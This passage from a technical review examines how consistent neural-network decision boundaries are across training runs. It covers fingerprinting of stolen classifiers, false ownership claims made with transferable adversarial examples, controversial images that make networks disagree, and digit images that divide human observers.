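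The control is also small. Even if none of 50 independent networks triggers a false alarm, the true rate could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The gap between 9% and 71% makes a rate that high unlikely for this recipe, but each dataset had only one target network, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the gap varies between targets.

### Copies made by retraining

A thief can copy a model without its weights by sending many images to the service, collecting its labels, and training a new network on them. Cao and colleagues did not test this kind of copying. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call such a copy a surrogate and a network trained on the true labels a reference model. They rebuilt IPGuard and found that surrogates matched on 17.6% of its points and reference models on 16.3%. These rates are almost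 the same, so an IPGuard fingerprint mostly does not carry over to a new network, even one trained on the original's labels.

Lukas and colleagues therefore looked for points on which surrogates follow the source model but reference models don't. They call them conferrable adversarial examples. For an altered image $x$ to which the source gives the wrong label $t$, the score is

$$\text{Confer}(x) = P_S\big(S(x)=t\big)\,\Big(1-P_R\big(R(x)=t\big)\Big),$$

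where $S$ is a random surrogate and $R$ a random reference model. The owner trains 18 of each, all with the source's architecture, and alters an image so that the surrogates on average favour a class that the reference models do not. Only points that score at least 0.95 on these 36 networks enter the fingerprint.

Scores were nearly perfect on the 36 networks used in the search but much lower on networks left out of it. On the latter, with the smallest limit on how much an image could change, surrogates gave the expected label to 85% of points and reference models did so for 42%, for an average score of 0.49. With the largest limit, the figures were 98% and 75%, and the average score fell to 0.24. Screening points against a few dozen networks therefore greatly overestimated how well they would work on new ones.

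A hundred such points can still identify a surrogate reliably. If the matches were independent, the match rate of a reference model that matches on 42% of points would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which is small compared with the gap of 43 percentage points. In a test on ten unseen surrogate and reference models, the fingerprint separated the two groups perfectly. IPGuard ranked a random surrogate above a random reference model only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

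Adversarial training removed the fingerprint, leaving surrogates with a matching rate of 15% at a slightly larger limit on the change. The fingerprint also failed when the thief started from a network pretrained on other images and had access to the owner's training images.

The reference models are more interesting for the question of shared boundaries. They were new networks trained on true labels, like the source, but at that slightly larger limit they gave the same wrong label to more than half of the points, compared with 10% for random guessing. Lukas and colleagues note that the fingerprint contained many pairs of similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. A network that mislabels an altered cat image will usually call it a dog, whatever its seed. IPGuard avoids such pairs by aiming for the least likely class.

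This suggests that runs share more of the border between cats and dogs than of the border between, say, cats and ships. But the two methods also search differently. An image that fools 18 surrogates, each trained from its own initial weights, has already been shown to work across runs, which may partly explain why the reference models match so often. Testing similar and dissimilar target classes with the same search method would separate the two explanations.

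### False accusations

A fingerprint may serve as evidence in a dispute, so a match with an innocent developer's model is a serious error. Such a match can happen by chance, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser can also cause one. The accuser departs from the agreed procedure by choosing adversarial examples that transfer widely and registering them as a fingerprint. Independent models give these examples the same wrong labels, so they appear to be stolen. Liu and colleagues argue that preventing this is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples altogether.

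*FIT-Print* (2025) reports that after such an attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. Even the single large gradient step was enough to claim some independent models as copies. In the earlier IPGuard experiments, one independent VGG16 network matched on 78% of the points made that way, more than two of the real copies did.

A sound procedure should therefore test the registered points on independent models before anyone relies on them. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) defines the false positive rate as the share of unrelated models that a fingerprint wrongly identifies as stolen, averaged over the protected models. If the unrelated models all have other architectures, a low rate doesn't rule out false matches with a model trained independently using the same architecture and training setup as the protected one.

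Recent tests have this weakness to some degree. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) tested independent image classifiers with ten architectures, and *LiteGuard* (2026) used nine, so both varied architecture and seed together. With IPGuard's points, the independent models with the highest matching rates had the same architecture as the owner's model. A collection of mixed architectures could therefore make a fingerprint look more distinctive than it is.

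*IrisFP* (2026) instead places the points near the intersection of all the decision boundaries, where every class has a similar score, and combines several points into one fingerprint. This plausibly makes chance matches less likely. Near a border between two classes, an independent network has a fair chance of assigning the same label by luck, but near a junction of ten classes there are many other labels it could assign. If it matched each point independently with a probability of 30%, it would match three points together only 2.7% of the time. The method also keeps only the fingerprints that best separate a set of pirated models from a set of independently trained ones. Given the experience with conferrable examples, it is important to check how well these fingerprints perform on new runs.

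### Images on which two models disagree

Psychologists and neuroscientists use neural networks as models of human vision, and they need to know which network behaves most like a person. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because accurate networks agree on how to label nearly all of them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead construct images on which two networks disagree and show these images to people. Since the networks' answers are incompatible, people's answers must count against at least one network.

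For networks $A$ and $B$ and classes $a$ and $b$, the controversiality of an image is

$$\min\{p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\},$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to the presence of class $a$. Suppose $A$ sees a 7 with a probability of 0.9 and a 3 with 0.1, while $B$ sees a 3 with 0.8 and a 7 with 0.05. The score is then 0.8. The search begins with random noise and changes the pixels to raise this score, and Golan and colleagues accepted images above 0.75. These images don't need to lie near either boundary. They lie in the space between the two boundaries, where one network has already changed its label and the other has not.

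| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and other models | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images per person | 720 | 420 |
| Ordinary images per person | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60, in two groups |

The people rated how likely each class was to be present in each image. Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's ratings with those of each model. As a benchmark, they correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else.

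On digits, the best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. On photographs, it was a network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. Every model fell short of the yardstick. The ranking depended on which images were used. On ordinary digits, the generative model predicted people's ratings less well than the standard classifiers did.

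Images generated to make two standard classifiers disagree usually meant nothing to people. One network confidently classified what looked like noise as a 3, and the other confidently classified it as a 7. The two networks' boundaries differed from each other, and both were far from any that a person would draw.

Golan and colleagues did not compare networks that differed only in their seed. As they acknowledge, they used one trained network for each model, so some of the disagreement may come from the seed and not from the architecture or training method. Their closest comparison was between a small VGG network and a version made of ten such networks, each trained to detect one digit. The two had error rates of 0.47% and 0.64%, but they gave incompatible answers to images that looked nothing like digits. Because they also differed in structure, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the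 seed.

The ranking is less exposed to this problem than any single image is. Each digit model was a target for only 160 of the 720 controversial images, so most of its score came from images made for other pairs. In the experiment with photographs, two groups of people saw separate batches of images, and their results were nearly identical. But both batches came from the same seven networks, so the experiment was repeated with new images and new people but not with new training runs.

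A simple, direct check would be to build images on which one run of $A$ and one run of $B$ disagree, then give them to fresh runs of both. If the fresh runs repeat the original answers, the images reflect a difference between recipes. Building images on which two runs of $A$ disagree would also show how much disagreement a change of seed alone can produce. Katzir and Elovici found that adversarial digits rarely kept their wrong label on a new run, so the answers to controversial images may not repeat either. Controversial images may do better, though, because the search pushes both networks to confident answers, and points deeper inside a region usually transfer more reliably.

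### Images that divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied disagreement between people by asking whether images from the boundary regions of networks would also be ambiguous to human observers. Using five types of classifier trained on MNIST, they generated half the images from one classifier at a time, aiming to make two digits equally probable, and the other half from pairs of classifiers, aiming to make each confident of a different digit.

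A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, kept the results close to real handwriting. Wei and colleagues also trained a network on people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?" and used it to guide image generation and filter out unrecognisable results. They then asked 400 people to name the digit in 500 images each. They excluded the 154 people who did badly on ordinary control digits, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

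More than half of the images produced some disagreement. On average, for nearly 80% of images, the two intended digits together made up at least four fifths of the answers. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if it met that condition and each intended digit got at least 10% of the answers. The success rate depended heavily on the pair, from more than 35% for 1 and 7, for 1 and 2, and for 4 and 9 to less than 3% for 7 and 8.

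This definition is generous because each image had only about six answers, so one dissenting answer (17%) was enough for a success. If 95% of all people would call an image a 3 and 5% would call it a 7, at least one of six people would answer 7 about 26% of the time. The pattern across thousands of images is informative, but a single "successful" image may not be very ambiguous.

Before fine-tuning, a network's uncertainty also predicted people's uncertainty poorly. For VGG, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, partly because about 30% of the images were made with VGG itself to force it to be either undecided or confident, regardless of what people would think. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned VGG on people's answers, the correlation on held-out data rose to 0.74. The original boundary therefore helped to find ambiguous images, but predicting how ambiguous they were required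 human data.

They also fine-tuned a separate network for each person. In a second experiment with 18 people, they used pairs of these networks to make images that two particular people should read as different digits. The share of images on which the two people chose different intended digits was about 3 percentage points higher than with the original images. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

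*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), a follow-up on facial expressions, found that people disagreed about most images and that their judgements varied more evenly than for digits. People also disagree about ordinary photographs of faces, so a comparison with such photographs is needed to measure how much disagreement the boundary images add.

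Wei and colleagues and Golan and colleagues both used networks that disagreed. People usually recognised an intended digit in Wei and colleagues' images, but most of the images Golan and colleagues made with pairs of standard classifiers meant nothing to people. The main difference is that Wei and colleagues kept their search close to real handwriting. Near real handwriting, part of the boundary follows real ambiguity in the task, such as a 4 that could be a 9. That part should be more stable across training runs, because the data contain such digits and every network has to learn where to divide them.

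No one has tested this prediction on networks that differ only in their random seed. The digit experiment used one trained network of each type, so all ten pairs combined different types of classifier. Training one more network of each type would be enough to test whether the images people disagree on also lie near a new network's boundary, and whether images they agree on do so less often.
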